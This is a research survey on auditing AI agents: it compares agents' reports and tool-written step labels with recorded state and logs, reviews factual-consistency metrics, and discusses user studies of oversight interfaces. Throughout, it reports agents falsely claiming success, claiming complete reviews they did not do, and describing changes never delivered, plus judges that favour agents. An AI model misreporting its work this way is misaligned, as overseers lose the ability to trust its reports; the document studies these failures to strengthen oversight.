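Several studies from 2026 compare agents' reports on their own work with records of what they did. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) looked for claims of success in runs whose final state showed a failure. In tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark, 616 of 1,730 failed runs ended with such a claim, or about 6 percent of all 9,876 runs. In AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps, agents can record "success" or "fail" in a database. Of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, 1,425 (76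 percent) were marked "success". These runs came from older models such as GPT-4o.

Advani also found that judge models were poor at spotting the false claims from the log alone. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65 on tau2-bench, even with the full task specification. They tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success. A model that writes labels from the same log might make the same mistake, which is a reason to compare its labels with the recorded state.

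Yang, He and colleagues examined individual claims that coding agents made in conversations with developers. They first collected cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted it was wrong or unsupported. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 235 (69 percent) overstated what the agent had achieved. Another 45 misreported something in the record, 42 gave a faulty technical explanation, and 28 credited work or evidence to the wrong thing. Some claims belonged to more than one group.

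That collection contains only errors that users noticed. To estimate how common such claims are, Yang, He and colleagues annotated a separate sample of 435 reports and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37 percent). They couldn't restore the computers the agents had used, so they relied on the conversation and the tool output in the logs. This left some claims unresolved, so the true share could be higher.

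*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested agents' claims about reading files. The researchers asked 12 models to review collections of files, for instance to check a billing service for security problems. Reading a file doesn't change it, so they checked the tool output instead. They counted a file as read if the agent had received at least one line found nowhere else in the collection. This rule is lenient because an agent could get credit for a long file after reading only one line.

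Agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (68 percent). A language model then compared each final report with the list of files the agent had read.

| Report after an incomplete review | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 409 | 53% |
| Didn't mention the gap | 213 | 28% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 20% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32 percent for agents that read something from every file. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and complicated because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, so these rates apply to demanding reviews and not to agents' work in general.

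In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had five AI models build or improve other agents. They compared the models' final reports with the actions, files and feedback from each run, and counted a report as unsupported only if these records contradicted it. They found that 6 of 42 reports on building new agents were unsupported, as were 3 of 19 on improving existing ones.

All nine of these reports were among the 40 that claimed completion. None of the other 21, which described partial completion or failure, conflicted with the records. If the nine contradictions had fallen at random among the 61 reports, the chance of all nine being among the 40 would have been about 2 percent. This supports checking claims of completion first, though a report of failure probably contains fewer claims that a record could contradict.

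Comparing files revealed one of these contradictions. A report described improvements to a program, such as safer ways of writing its output. The model had made these improvements in a later version that it didn't deliver. The file it delivered was byte-for-byte identical to the one it had started with.

Wang, Qian and colleagues also checked agents that the models had modified. In 13 of the 33 runs that produced a working submission, the modified agent reported outcomes that its own logs or state contradicted. In one test, an agent reported that it had applied a set of changes exactly once, but the record showed that it had applied none of them on the local machine, where a file was still missing.

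The rates from these studies aren't directly comparable. Wang, Qian and colleagues counted only contradictions; Yang, He and colleagues also counted claims that went beyond the evidence; and Smyth and colleagues separately counted failures to mention a gap.

A search for false claims would miss omissions. Suppose a missing file blocks an agent's work and the agent doesn't report it. The log would probably contain the error message, and a separate tool could include it in the label.

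### What carries over to a separate tool's labels

All these studies test what agents wrote about their own work, so their error rates don't apply to labels from a separate tool. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward agents for appearing to finish a task, but a tool that only labels the log has no unfinished work of its own to present as complete.

The method also works for labels, because a claim is true or false whoever wrote it. "Review the billing service" could be a misleading label for a step in which the agent opened 12 of 40 files, and the check that Smyth and colleagues used would show this. The most common error in the study by Yang, He and colleagues could easily appear in labels too. For example, an agent might edit the code that sets up a database, and the tool might label the step "Fix the database setup" even though nothing in the step shows that the database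 now works. "Edit the database setup" would be safer unless a later test succeeds.

A tool can also copy an agent's error. If an agent uploads code to the wrong repository and writes "Done", the tool may label the step "Deliver the code". Researchers could measure this by giving a tool the same logs with and without the agent's messages, then comparing how many labels contradict the recorded state in each case.

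### What a comparison of states can't show

This check can miss reading that a label leaves out. In the original summary, the step labelled "Find a hotel" also includes copying the March totals. Apart from the clipboard, the step changed nothing that the tool would normally record, and the label implies no change, so it passes. The label would also pass if the agent had read private messages while looking for a hotel. Only the action log or a server's access log could show what the agent had read.

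Benchmark developers can save every table because they run the services. An ordinary user's tool can read the user's files and accounts but not the hotel's database or Ana's inbox. Benchmarks also omit some effects. Pysklo and colleagues treat notifications as irrelevant to their grading, but a user would care if changing a sharing setting had sent a notice to the whole sales team.

A record can also omit something that matters only later. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes two runs whose recorded end states passed as equivalent. The same request then produced different results in the two runs because their random-number generators were in different states, which the record left out. On an ordinary computer, a record might similarly omit which folder a command window is open in. A later command to delete everything in the current folder could be harmless or disastrous,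 depending on the folder.

Messages arrive, programs update themselves and colleagues edit shared files while the agent works. Khurdi could attribute nearly every difference to the agent because repeated runs of the simulated systems differed only in their timestamps. On a real computer, the tool would need a record of which account or program made each change. Even that record won't always separate the agent's changes from the user's, because an agent often works through the user's own account. Ignoring more kinds of change reduces false alarms, but side effects of those kinds can then go unnoticed.

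Delays cause the opposite error. If a booking takes a minute to appear in the hotel's records, a tool that checks immediately will report the change as missing even though the label is true. Waiting helps, but the agent may have begun the next step by then, and that step's changes will be mixed with the late ones. It is better to mark the booking as "not yet confirmed" and check again at the end of the run.

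An agent can reach the right state in an unacceptable way. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues, who found that 27 to 78 percent of the successes reported on an earlier version of tau2-bench broke a required procedure, for example by skipping a policy check. You can't tell from a final state that matches the goal whether the agent skipped a check, unless passing the check would have left a record.

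Wang, Qian and colleagues give an example in which only part of the state was correct. After someone cancelled a job, late messages about it were supposed to change nothing. The job correctly stayed cancelled, but the system accepted 80 late messages and its audit log grew from 1 entry to 81. Checking only the job's status would have missed this error. Here the extra audit entries revealed the problem, but in other cases only the order of actions in the action log can show what went wrong.

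When the agent pressed "Pay" and left at a total of €430, the recorded state showed no booking and no charge. The agent may have only been checking the full price, its card may have been declined, or it may have tried to book and given up when it saw the total. Comparing the label with the recorded state can prove that "Complete the booking" is false, but it can't show which of these explanations is correct.

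## Applying factual-consistency measures from text summarization

When the recorded state is missing or incomplete, a tool or researcher can compare the labels with the log itself. Text summarization researchers have long compared summaries with their sources, and some of their measures can be adapted to logs.

### How the measures work on text

The oldest automatic scores count the words a summary shares with a reference text. "The hotel accepted the payment" and "the hotel refused the payment" differ by only one word, so these scores often miss false statements. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) traces the methods that followed.

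Entailment models estimate whether a text supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. SummaC, from 2022, uses such a model to compare every sentence of a summary with every sentence of the source. It takes the highest support score for each summary sentence and averages these scores.

Question-answering methods, such as QAGS (2020), generate questions from the summary and answer them twice, once using the summary and once using the source. If the answers differ, the summary probably contains an error.

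Claim-based methods split a text into single statements and check each one. FActScore, from 2023, reports the share of statements that an outside source such as Wikipedia supports. More recently, researchers have asked a language model, called a judge model, whether a text is accurate.

Current checkers often combine these methods. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) presents HallDetect, which uses a language model to split the summary into claims. HallDetect then cuts the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 excerpts and uses a small entailment model to compare each claim with each excerpt.

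- Claim score = strongest support from any excerpt − strongest contradiction from any excerpt

HallDetect combines the claim scores with a geometric mean, which a single low score reduces more than it would an ordinary average. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.70 but a geometric mean of 0.52. If any claim scores zero or less, HallDetect flags the whole summary, because one false statement can make a document useless to an auditor.

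Splitting text into claims seems fairly reliable. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two people checked 410 automatically extracted claims. One claim misstated the original text, and 13 made sense only in context.

Checking claims is harder, and accuracy depends heavily on whether the judge has the source text. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested three judge models with and without it. The paper reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of correct items it leaves alone, with 0.5 being chance. The judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it.

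Kumar and colleagues also found that a small entailment model could match a language model at finding errors in text that stays close to its source. On summaries that paraphrase the source, the small model's balanced accuracy fell to 0.522, barely above chance. Labels paraphrase much more than most summaries do. The label "Email Ana the figures" shares almost no words with "pastes the totals" or "sends the message", so checking labels probably requires a language model.

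### What changes when the source is a log

An entailment model works on text, so an event such as a click at a pair of coordinates must first be described in words, and the description may be wrong or incomplete. At event 15 of the hotel log, the agent made the spreadsheet accessible to anyone with the link. If the labelling tool and the judge both receive only the description "changed a setting", neither has enough information to identify that change. The judge therefore needs the screens or tool results as well as the descriptions.

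A log also records a changing situation, while an article usually describes a settled one. Suppose some tests fail, the agent repairs the code, and the tests pass. HallDetect might give the claim "the tests pass" a support score of 0.95 from the later excerpt and a contradiction score of 0.97 from the earlier one. The claim would then score −0.02, and HallDetect would flag it even though it is true. As Yang, He and colleagues point out, a single report can refer to several steps and to past states, so a checker has to determine which moment each claim describes.

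Splitting a summary into claims can also discard the order of events. "Checked the total, then paid" becomes two claims, and both would still be true if the agent had paid first, so the order has to be a separate claim.

Counts cause a similar problem because there may be no single excerpt that supports them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found reports of "modified 39 files" and "added 62 new tests" in sessions where the log showed only a few edits and a commit, with nothing that could confirm either number.

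Many labels state a purpose, which the log may neither support nor contradict. HallDetect gives such a claim a score near zero, so a strict checker would reject most purpose labels. A lenient judge would accept any plausible purpose, including the usual one when the actual one was different. Scoring purposes separately, as supported, contradicted or undetermined, is clearer.

### Precision and coverage in the hotel example

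Two simple measures capture invention and omission.

- Precision = claims that the log supports / claims in the labels
- Coverage = important facts that the labels convey / important facts in the log

The three labels in the example are "Find a hotel", "Complete the booking" and "Email Ana the figures". They contain four claims: the agent found a hotel, completed a booking, emailed Ana, and included the figures. The log supports all four, so precision is 1.00.

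Each label also implies that the events under it were part of what it describes. Strictly, this is false for all three labels. The hotel search didn't include copying the March totals, the booking didn't require saving the card, and the email didn't require sharing the spreadsheet. Counting these three implied claims lowers precision to 4/7, or 0.57. A researcher who checks only the words of the labels will miss these false claims.

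Coverage requires a list of what happened.

| Fact | Events | Do the labels convey it? |
|---|---|---|
| Searched for a hotel | 1–5 | Yes |
| Copied the March totals from the spreadsheet | 6–7 | No |
| Gave the hotel the guest's details | 10 | Yes, by implication |
| Let the hotel site keep the card | 11 | No |
| Reserved and paid for the room | 9, 12 | Yes |
| Sent Ana the totals | 13, 14, 16 | Yes |
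| Opened the spreadsheet to anyone with the link | 15 | No |

Coverage is also 4/7, or 0.57. The list leaves out event 8, the return to the listing. If someone else counted opening the reply, pasting the totals and sending the message as three separate facts, coverage would rise to 6/9, or 0.67, with the same labels. Comparisons between tools therefore need a fixed list of facts.

### Bi-Fact

*Bi-Fact* (Caduri, Efros and colleagues, 2025) compares intents inferred from interface logs with reference intents, fact by fact and in both directions. A language model splits the reference intent into facts, then splits the predicted intent in a matching way. Recall is the share of reference facts that the prediction implies, and precision is the share of predicted facts that the reference implies. Cohen and colleagues later used this method to score the two-stage system described earlier.

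For example, if the reference is "book a business-class flight to Paris" and the prediction is "book a flight to Paris", the prediction contains two of the three reference facts and adds none, so recall is 0.67 and precision is 1.00. A single score for the whole sentence would not show that the only problem was a missing detail.

Caduri and colleagues tested Bi-Fact on 400 pairs of intents that people had labeled as matching or not, using a tenth of the pairs to set thresholds. Its kappa with the human labels was 0.508, compared with 0.467 for an entailment model and at most 0.323 for word-overlap measures. On 36 pairs that people had split into facts by hand, Bi-Fact's F1 scores had a correlation of 0.781 with the human ones.

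Bi-Fact agreed with people more often overall than the entailment model did, but it also accepted more false matches. People judged that about 34 percent of the pairs Bi-Fact accepted didn't match, compared with about 10 percent for the entailment model, which missed many more true matches. Someone checking an agent's work might prefer missed matches to false ones.

Bi-Fact also compares the prediction with a reference intent rather than with the log. In the hotel example, the natural reference is the user's request. All four claims in the labels fit it, so precision is 1.00. If the tool added that the agent had saved the card and shared the spreadsheet, the summary would be more informative, but two of its six claims would not appear in the request, and precision would fall to 0.67. To score summaries of agents' work, researchers should replace the request with a list of what happened.

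### What agents' reports leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents' reports referred to 9.4 percent of actions. This figure measures coverage, with every action counting equally.

They also tested how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report. They gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the report implied, but not to add actions just because a competent agent would probably have taken them. They then compared the number of actions of each type with the true log. F1 averaged 0.20 across 5,289 sessions.

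Both figures depend heavily on length. Each claim could match at most one action, so a report with the median four claims could cover at most 6.8 percent of the median 59 actions. A claim such as "updated all the test files" would count as one action even if the agent had edited twelve files. A perfectly accurate list of four actions would have an F1 of only 0.13 against a log of 59, close to the study's median of 0.14. The results therefore show that reports are short, but reveal little about whether they leave out the right things.

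Low coverage of the log wasn't a useful warning sign either. Reports omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the log in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code than in other sessions. The F1 score for reconstructing the log had almost no correlation with how far the agent had departed from its plan.

### Should a summary lose points for leaving things out?

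A summary has to omit things, which is an objection to measuring coverage. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge that a report mentioning every action would be as long as the log. If every event counts equally, a tool can raise its coverage by listing scrolls and page loads, which makes the summary worse.

The usual solution is to weight facts by importance. *OmitEHR* (2026), which concerns summaries of hospital records, separately assesses whether a sentence in the record belongs in the summary and whether the summary includes it. The system selects a fixed number of the most important sentences and shows a reviewer the ones the summary leaves out. Selecting more sentences catches more omissions but gives the reviewer more to read.

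It also distinguishes facts that a summary states directly from those it reflects indirectly. This distinction would be useful for labels, since "Complete the booking" implies a payment without mentioning one.

The weights greatly affect the scores in the hotel example. The table gives the weighted share of the seven facts that each summary conveys. In the middle column, the card, the payment, the message and the sharing change each count ten times as much as the other facts. In the last column, only the two unrequested changes get this tenfold weight.

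| Summary | Equal weights | Consequential facts × 10 | Unrequested changes × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's three labels | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| The careful reader's four labels | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| The tool's labels plus the two unrequested changes | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The tool's labels still score 0.51 in the middle column because they mention the payment and the message, both of which the user had asked for. The last column is better for finding surprises, but it would barely penalize a summary that omitted the payment, so it would be less useful for a user following progress.

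Importance is also hard to learn from examples. *OmitEHR* learns which sentences matter from summaries that clinicians wrote. A tool trained the same way on existing action summaries might repeat their omissions. For example, if those summaries never mentioned saved cards, the tool would learn to treat saved cards as unimportant.

Even with a list of important facts, detecting an omission is difficult because the summary contains no false statement to check. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) therefore replaces one fact in the source with a plausible alternative, such as "three quarters" with "two thirds", and measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the same summary. The probability should fall if the summary includes the fact and change little if the summary omits it.

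The method was tested on 80 pairs of meeting summaries that differed in whether they included a particular fact. The score was the probability of correctly ranking a summary that omitted the fact above one that included it, so random guessing would score 0.5. The method scored 0.764 to 0.825, compared with 0.640 for the best method that only compared texts. Correcting for the effect of merely rewording the source lowered the score to between 0.591 and 0.624, so much of the signal came from wording. The language models had at most 14 billion parameters, and larger ones might do better.

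In the hotel log, one could replace "anyone with the link" with "only Ana" and see whether the summary "Email Ana the figures" became less probable. It probably wouldn't, which would reveal that the summary omits the sharing change. But someone would first have to choose that fact to test.

A judge that must search for omissions can also skip less of the log. Kumar and colleagues found that a judge given only the most relevant 11 percent of a source kept 98 percent of its ability to find errors. This saves money when checking what a label claims. But for "Email Ana the figures", the most relevant events are pasting the totals and sending the message. A judge given only those events would confirm the label and miss the sharing change.

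### A judge that favoured the agent

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used simple rules to match claims that named a file or command, and a language model judged most of the others. To check the model, they took 99 of its decisions and judged by hand whether the log supported each claim.

| | Judge: supported | Judge: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| **By hand: supported** | 29 | 7 |
| **By hand: unsupported** | 37 | 26 |

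The judge and the human coder agreed on 56 percent of the claims, with a kappa of 0.185. The judge accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the coder rejected, but rejected only 7 of the 36 that the coder accepted. Its errors mostly favoured the agent, so Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich drew no conclusions from its estimate that 35.3 percent of all claims were unsupported and treated that figure as a lower bound.

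A judge like this also makes good and bad tools harder to tell apart. Suppose the log supports 90 percent of one tool's claims and 70 percent of another's. With the error rates in the table, the judge would mark about 78 percent of the first tool's claims and 74 percent of the second's as supported. The 20-point difference would shrink to about 4 points, which a small study could easily miss.

Judges do much better on some other tasks. In *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark for understanding long documents, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with people on whether statements were consistent with the source, with kappas of 0.77 to 0.79. This doesn't prove that logs are harder, because the judges and tasks both differed and the 99 claims included only those that simple rules couldn't settle. But a judge that does well on documents still needs a human check on logs.

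### One toolkit, several scores

In the pipeline that Wang and colleagues built, the judge rated actions as consistent with the goal in an average of 92.8 percent of steps in human workflows and 95.6 percent in agents' workflows. The judge was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had also written the goals. Its agreement with human judgments had a kappa of 0.637, much higher than in the self-report study.

However, labels could pass this check easily. Wang and colleagues instruct the judge, in the prompt in their appendix, to answer YES if the actions attempt to make progress towards the goal, even if they don't achieve it, or if the judge receives no actions. "Complete the booking" would pass even for the agent that left the site at €430, since its earlier actions looked like progress towards a booking. Wang and colleagues don't instruct the judge to check whether the label leaves anything out.

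Jiang and colleagues later used the same toolkit as a baseline for their system, Task Model Induction. They ran it on 38 of the human recordings, with GPT-5.4 writing the summaries. Two judges decided whether each step description faithfully summarized what had happened.

| Source of the step descriptions | Accurate according to GPT-5.5 | Accurate according to Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' toolkit | 30.3% | 68.6% |
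| One-pass generation by GPT-5.4 | 23.4% | 47.8% |
| Task Model Induction | 74.9% | 87.8% |

The two studies used different models to write the steps, different judges and different questions, so the difference between 92.8 and 30.3 percent does not show that the toolkit's accuracy fell. A description can be consistent with an attempt to reach a goal but still be a poor account of what happened.

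The 30.3 and 68.6 percent figures are comparable because both judges scored the toolkit's output by the same written criteria. Claude Sonnet 5 covered only 35 of the 38 sessions, but its average would still be about 63 percent if the other three had scored zero, so most of the gap comes from the judges.

This does not necessarily conflict with the finding by Kumar and colleagues that a judge's input matters more than the choice of judge, because balanced accuracy can hide differences in strictness. A judge that rejects nearly everything doubtful and one that accepts nearly everything plausible can have the same balanced accuracy but report very different pass rates.

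Both judges ranked the three methods in the same order on description accuracy, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages. Task Model Induction led the toolkit by 45 points with one judge and 19 with the other. The judges disagreed even on the ranking when they assessed whether each goal grouped related work, with GPT-5.5 placing one-pass generation first of the three and Claude Sonnet 5 placing it last.

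Two annotators scored 20 sessions, but they rated only the output of Task Model Induction, so their ratings don't establish which judge was right about the toolkit. The annotators agreed on 85 percent of their yes-or-no judgments, with a kappa of 0.48, and both judges' pass rates fell within the range of the annotators' own. A human check of the toolkit's summaries would be more informative because the judges disagreed most about those.

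According to GPT-5.5, Task Model Induction's descriptions of people correcting errors or searching for something were also less accurate (66.7 percent) than its descriptions of straightforward work (79.9 percent). An average over all steps can therefore overstate accuracy for the parts of a log that most need explaining.

### Broad steps pass more easily

Vague labels pass consistency checks as easily as they pass checks against recorded state, so a tool can raise its score by producing fewer, broader steps. Jiang and colleagues found this effect when they compared their full system with a version that built goals and procedures in a single pass.

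They checked whether each goal grouped related work, avoided overlap with neighbouring goals, was a sensible size, fitted the larger goal above it, and began and ended in the right places. The table shows how many goals passed all five checks.

| Method | Goals per session | Passed, GPT-5.5 | Valid goals per session, GPT-5.5 | Passed, Claude Sonnet 5 | Valid goals per session, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
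| One-pass generation | 3.8 | 27.4% | 1.1 | 10.3% | 0.4 |
| Single-pass version of Task Model Induction | 8.6 | 70.2% | 6.0 | 59.7% | 5.1 |
| Full Task Model Induction | 19.5 | 59.0% | 11.5 | 78.1% | 15.2 |
| Wang and colleagues' toolkit | about 106 | 0.9% | 0.9 | 8.4% | 8.9 |

With GPT-5.5 as judge, the single-pass version had a higher pass rate than the full system but produced about half as many valid goals. It included repairs, repeated checks and other awkward parts of the log in broader goals, where they were less likely to cause a failure. The full system gave those parts their own goals, which the judge often rejected.

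Counting valid goals corrects for this but could reward needless splitting. The checks for size and overlap prevented that here, since the toolkit's hundred or so steps produced few valid goals. Researchers should therefore report the number of steps, the pass rate and the number of valid steps together, along with coverage to show what the broad steps leave out.

### Testing the measure itself

Researchers can check a measure by giving it labels with known errors. Gharsallah and colleagues did this for answers to factual questions. They produced four versions of a correct answer with progressively more errors, such as wrong dates and names, and tested whether each measure's score fell as errors increased. Methods that split answers into claims tracked the decline in accuracy better than judge models that scored whole answers.

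A similar test for action logs would need other kinds of errors. A researcher could start with accurate labels for the hotel log, then reverse two actions, change a count, replace "check the full price" with "complete the booking", or delete the mention of the shared spreadsheet. The deletion is the most important test for omission because every remaining claim would still be true. If the score doesn't change after the deletion, the measure can't detect this omission, which is the error the user most needs to know about.

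## Testing what users understand from grouped and raw logs

The measures so far score a summary against a reference, the recorded state, or the log, without involving any readers. They can show that "Email Ana the figures" leaves out the sharing change, but not whether a user reading the whole log would have noticed it. To find out, researchers have to give people logs and ask them questions.

### What a test has to measure

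Suppose people review records of several agent runs. Some runs contain a fault, such as an unrequested sharing change, and others don't. After each one, the reviewers say whether anything is wrong. Researchers need at least five measurements:

- Hit rate = faulty runs in which the user raises an alarm / all faulty runs
- False-alarm rate = correct runs in which the user raises an alarm / all correct runs
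- Memory = share of questions about what the agent did that the user answers correctly once the display has gone
- Time = how long the user takes to decide
- Confidence when wrong = how sure the user is after missing a fault or raising a false alarm

The hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because someone who objects to every run will catch every fault. Both measures come from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) applies the same measures to explanations of automatic recommendations.

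Confidence matters because a user who is sure that nothing is wrong probably won't look again or ask someone, whereas an unsure user might.

### Three studies of one agent

The closest evidence comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, in which Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues ran three studies with 12 people each. All participants worked at a large technology firm and had some experience with agents. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web and runs code. Its interface shows a plan, a line of text for each action, and screenshots. The actions under each planned step can be collapsed into a short summary, so the display is a grouped log that users can expand.

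In the formative study, participants ran the agent on three tasks at once. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or broke down, the participant and agent together got a pizza order wrong in 1 of 9 attempts, a list of tuna recipes wrong in 5 of 10, and the savings from annual aquarium passes wrong in 10 of 12.

The one failed pizza order also included garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant believed this, but the agent had added only two. Opening the step would not have revealed the error, because the log itself was wrong. The participant would have had to look at the cart.

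In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer. These figures don't give a rate of error detection, because they describe what participant and agent achieved together, and participants could change the plan or try again.

In the next study, twelve people, eight of them from the formative study, judged whether the agent's finished answers were correct. They used three designs that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had prepared by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation design gave a written answer with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

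| Design | Wrong answers detected | Right answers accepted | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 427 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 294 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 542 seconds |

The flowchart most resembles a list of labelled steps, and its users detected the fewest errors. Participants who accepted wrong answers often explained that the process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A list of plausible step labels could easily give the same false reassurance.

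The comparison is weak, though. Each design had its own three tasks, so the flowchart's tasks may have been harder. The gap between 39 and 65 percent is only six judgments (9 of 23 against 15 of 23). The researchers also accepted "insufficient information to confirm" as a correct response for both wrong answers in the citation design, but for only one of the two in each of the other designs.

The controlled study fixed the problem with the tasks. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with a copy of the original interface and four with a new one. Half the answers in each set were wrong. The new interface kept the agent's log and added the list of requirements and assumptions. It also highlighted the relevant text and screenshots and linked them to the list.

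The researchers reported their results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. A standard deviation describes how widely individual results vary.

- g = (average with the new interface − average with the old one) / pooled standard deviation × correction for small samples

For example, participants who found an error took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old one. Dividing the difference of −41 seconds by the pooled standard deviation of about 62 gives −0.67, which the correction changes to −0.65. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, regardless of sign. The 95% interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the data are also compatible with no gain in speed.

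Overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 73 to 77 percent (g = 0.18), or from 35 to 37 correct judgments out of 48. Readers can work out from the published averages where the two extra correct judgments came from.

| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers detected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Confidence after detecting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
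| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

People detected the same number of errors with the new interface as with the old one. The gain came entirely from two fewer false alarms, which could easily be due to chance.

More worryingly, participants who missed an error were more than a point more confident with the new interface than with the old one (g = 0.85, interval 0.01 to 1.88). With the old interface, people were noticeably less confident when they wrongly accepted an answer than when they rightly accepted one, so low confidence gave some warning of a mistake. That warning disappeared with the new interface. This finding is based on only 11 missed errors in each condition, so it needs to be replicated.

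Part of the reason may be the green ticks in the list of requirements, which the researchers suggest may have raised confidence. They filled in the list from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick. A step summary has no ticks, but a short list of finished steps may look similarly complete.

Both interfaces contained the same log, so the controlled study tests the effect of adding a checklist and links to it. The study can't show whether grouping the actions helped or hurt.

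### Tests of other displays

The eight participants in the *AgentGUI* study found information faster with the new interface than with Hermes Dashboard, an existing visual tool, and answered more questions correctly (93 percent against 80). The study did not compare the interface with a raw log. One person scored only 50 percent with the dashboard, and without that score its average would be about 84 percent. Participants were also told where to find the relevant information, so the study measures how well people can look things up, but a user checking an agent often doesn't know that there is anything to look up.

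In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's actions as a graph. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about excerpts from real sessions, five with the graph and five with the ordinary text log of OpenCode, a coding agent. They answered 95 percent of the questions correctly with the graph and 76 percent with the log. They took 44 seconds per question with the graph and 100 seconds with the log.

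VibeTrace groups actions into stages, but it also adds arrows and icons and marks failed actions in red. Users could answer a question about where a run went wrong from the red marks alone. The marks would not help with the hotel log, because ticking "save card" and opening the spreadsheet to outsiders both succeeded.

In *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, Joshi (2026) had ten software developers and ten people in non-technical jobs try to explain why coding agents had failed. Participants did badly when they used raw logs.

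| Material | Root cause identified, developers | Root cause identified, non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log | 42% | 18% |
| Raw log with a chatbot's explanation | 68% | 52% |
| Report with a diagram, an explanation and recommended fixes | 89% | 76% |

The report stated the cause of the failure, so the test partly measured whether people could read it there. Participants knew that every run had failed, so they could not raise a false alarm. *AgentStepper* (2026) describes a similar comparison of a debugger with ordinary tools. For each of two faulty agent programs, three people found the bug with the debugger and one found it without. The debugger also showed how the agent had changed the code along the way, which is hard to piece together from a log.

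In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) kept the display the same and varied how visible the fault was. They had 36 programmers complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, with a comment that pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks.

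Participants easily identified the visible defects but fixed only 28 of 71 silent ones. For 34 of the 43 silent defects they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

Dissanayake and colleagues also traced where the checking broke down:

| Stage reached with a silent defect | Tasks out of 71 |
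|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked a risk that followed from the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. In five tasks, they saw the revealing evidence but misread it. If a study of step summaries counted opening a step as checking it, these participants would seem far more careful than they were.

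The table compares what each of the larger studies varied.

| Study | People | Comparison | What differed besides grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, controlled study | 12 | Same log with and without a checklist | Checklist, highlights and links; the grouping stayed the same |
| *AgentGUI* | 8 | New interface and an existing dashboard | The whole layout |
| Yan and colleagues | 20 | Graph and text log | Arrows, icons, colours and linked views |
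| Joshi | 20 | Report, chatbot explanation and raw log | Explanations, a diagram and recommended fixes |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 | Correct code, silent defects and visible defects | The display stayed the same |

None of these studies varies grouping alone. A search of recent preprints also found no direct comparison between a raw log and a grouped version of it with planted grouping errors, although older work may contain one. We therefore do not know how much the errors described in earlier sections harm users' understanding.

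### An experiment that varies only the grouping

A direct test would show people the same agent runs in three displays:

- Raw: a one-line description of every event, in order.
- Grouped: the step labels only.
- Expandable: the same labels, each of which opens to show the raw descriptions of its events.

Everything else should stay the same, including the wording of the events and the user's original request. All three displays should leave out colours, diagrams and the agent's own report. The expandable display matters most in practice, because people who review logs ask for it. Experts interviewed for *InconLens* (2026), a tool for comparing agent runs, wanted to move from summaries to individual messages and original logs. Participants in the study of the three designs also asked for an overview that opened into detail.

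The experiment has to separate faults in the agent's work from errors in the summary. A raw log has no step labels, so researchers can't plant a labelling error in it. But they can ask participants who see any of the displays whether the agent did what the user wanted and nothing else that matters. They can then test whether an error in the summary makes participants' answers less accurate.

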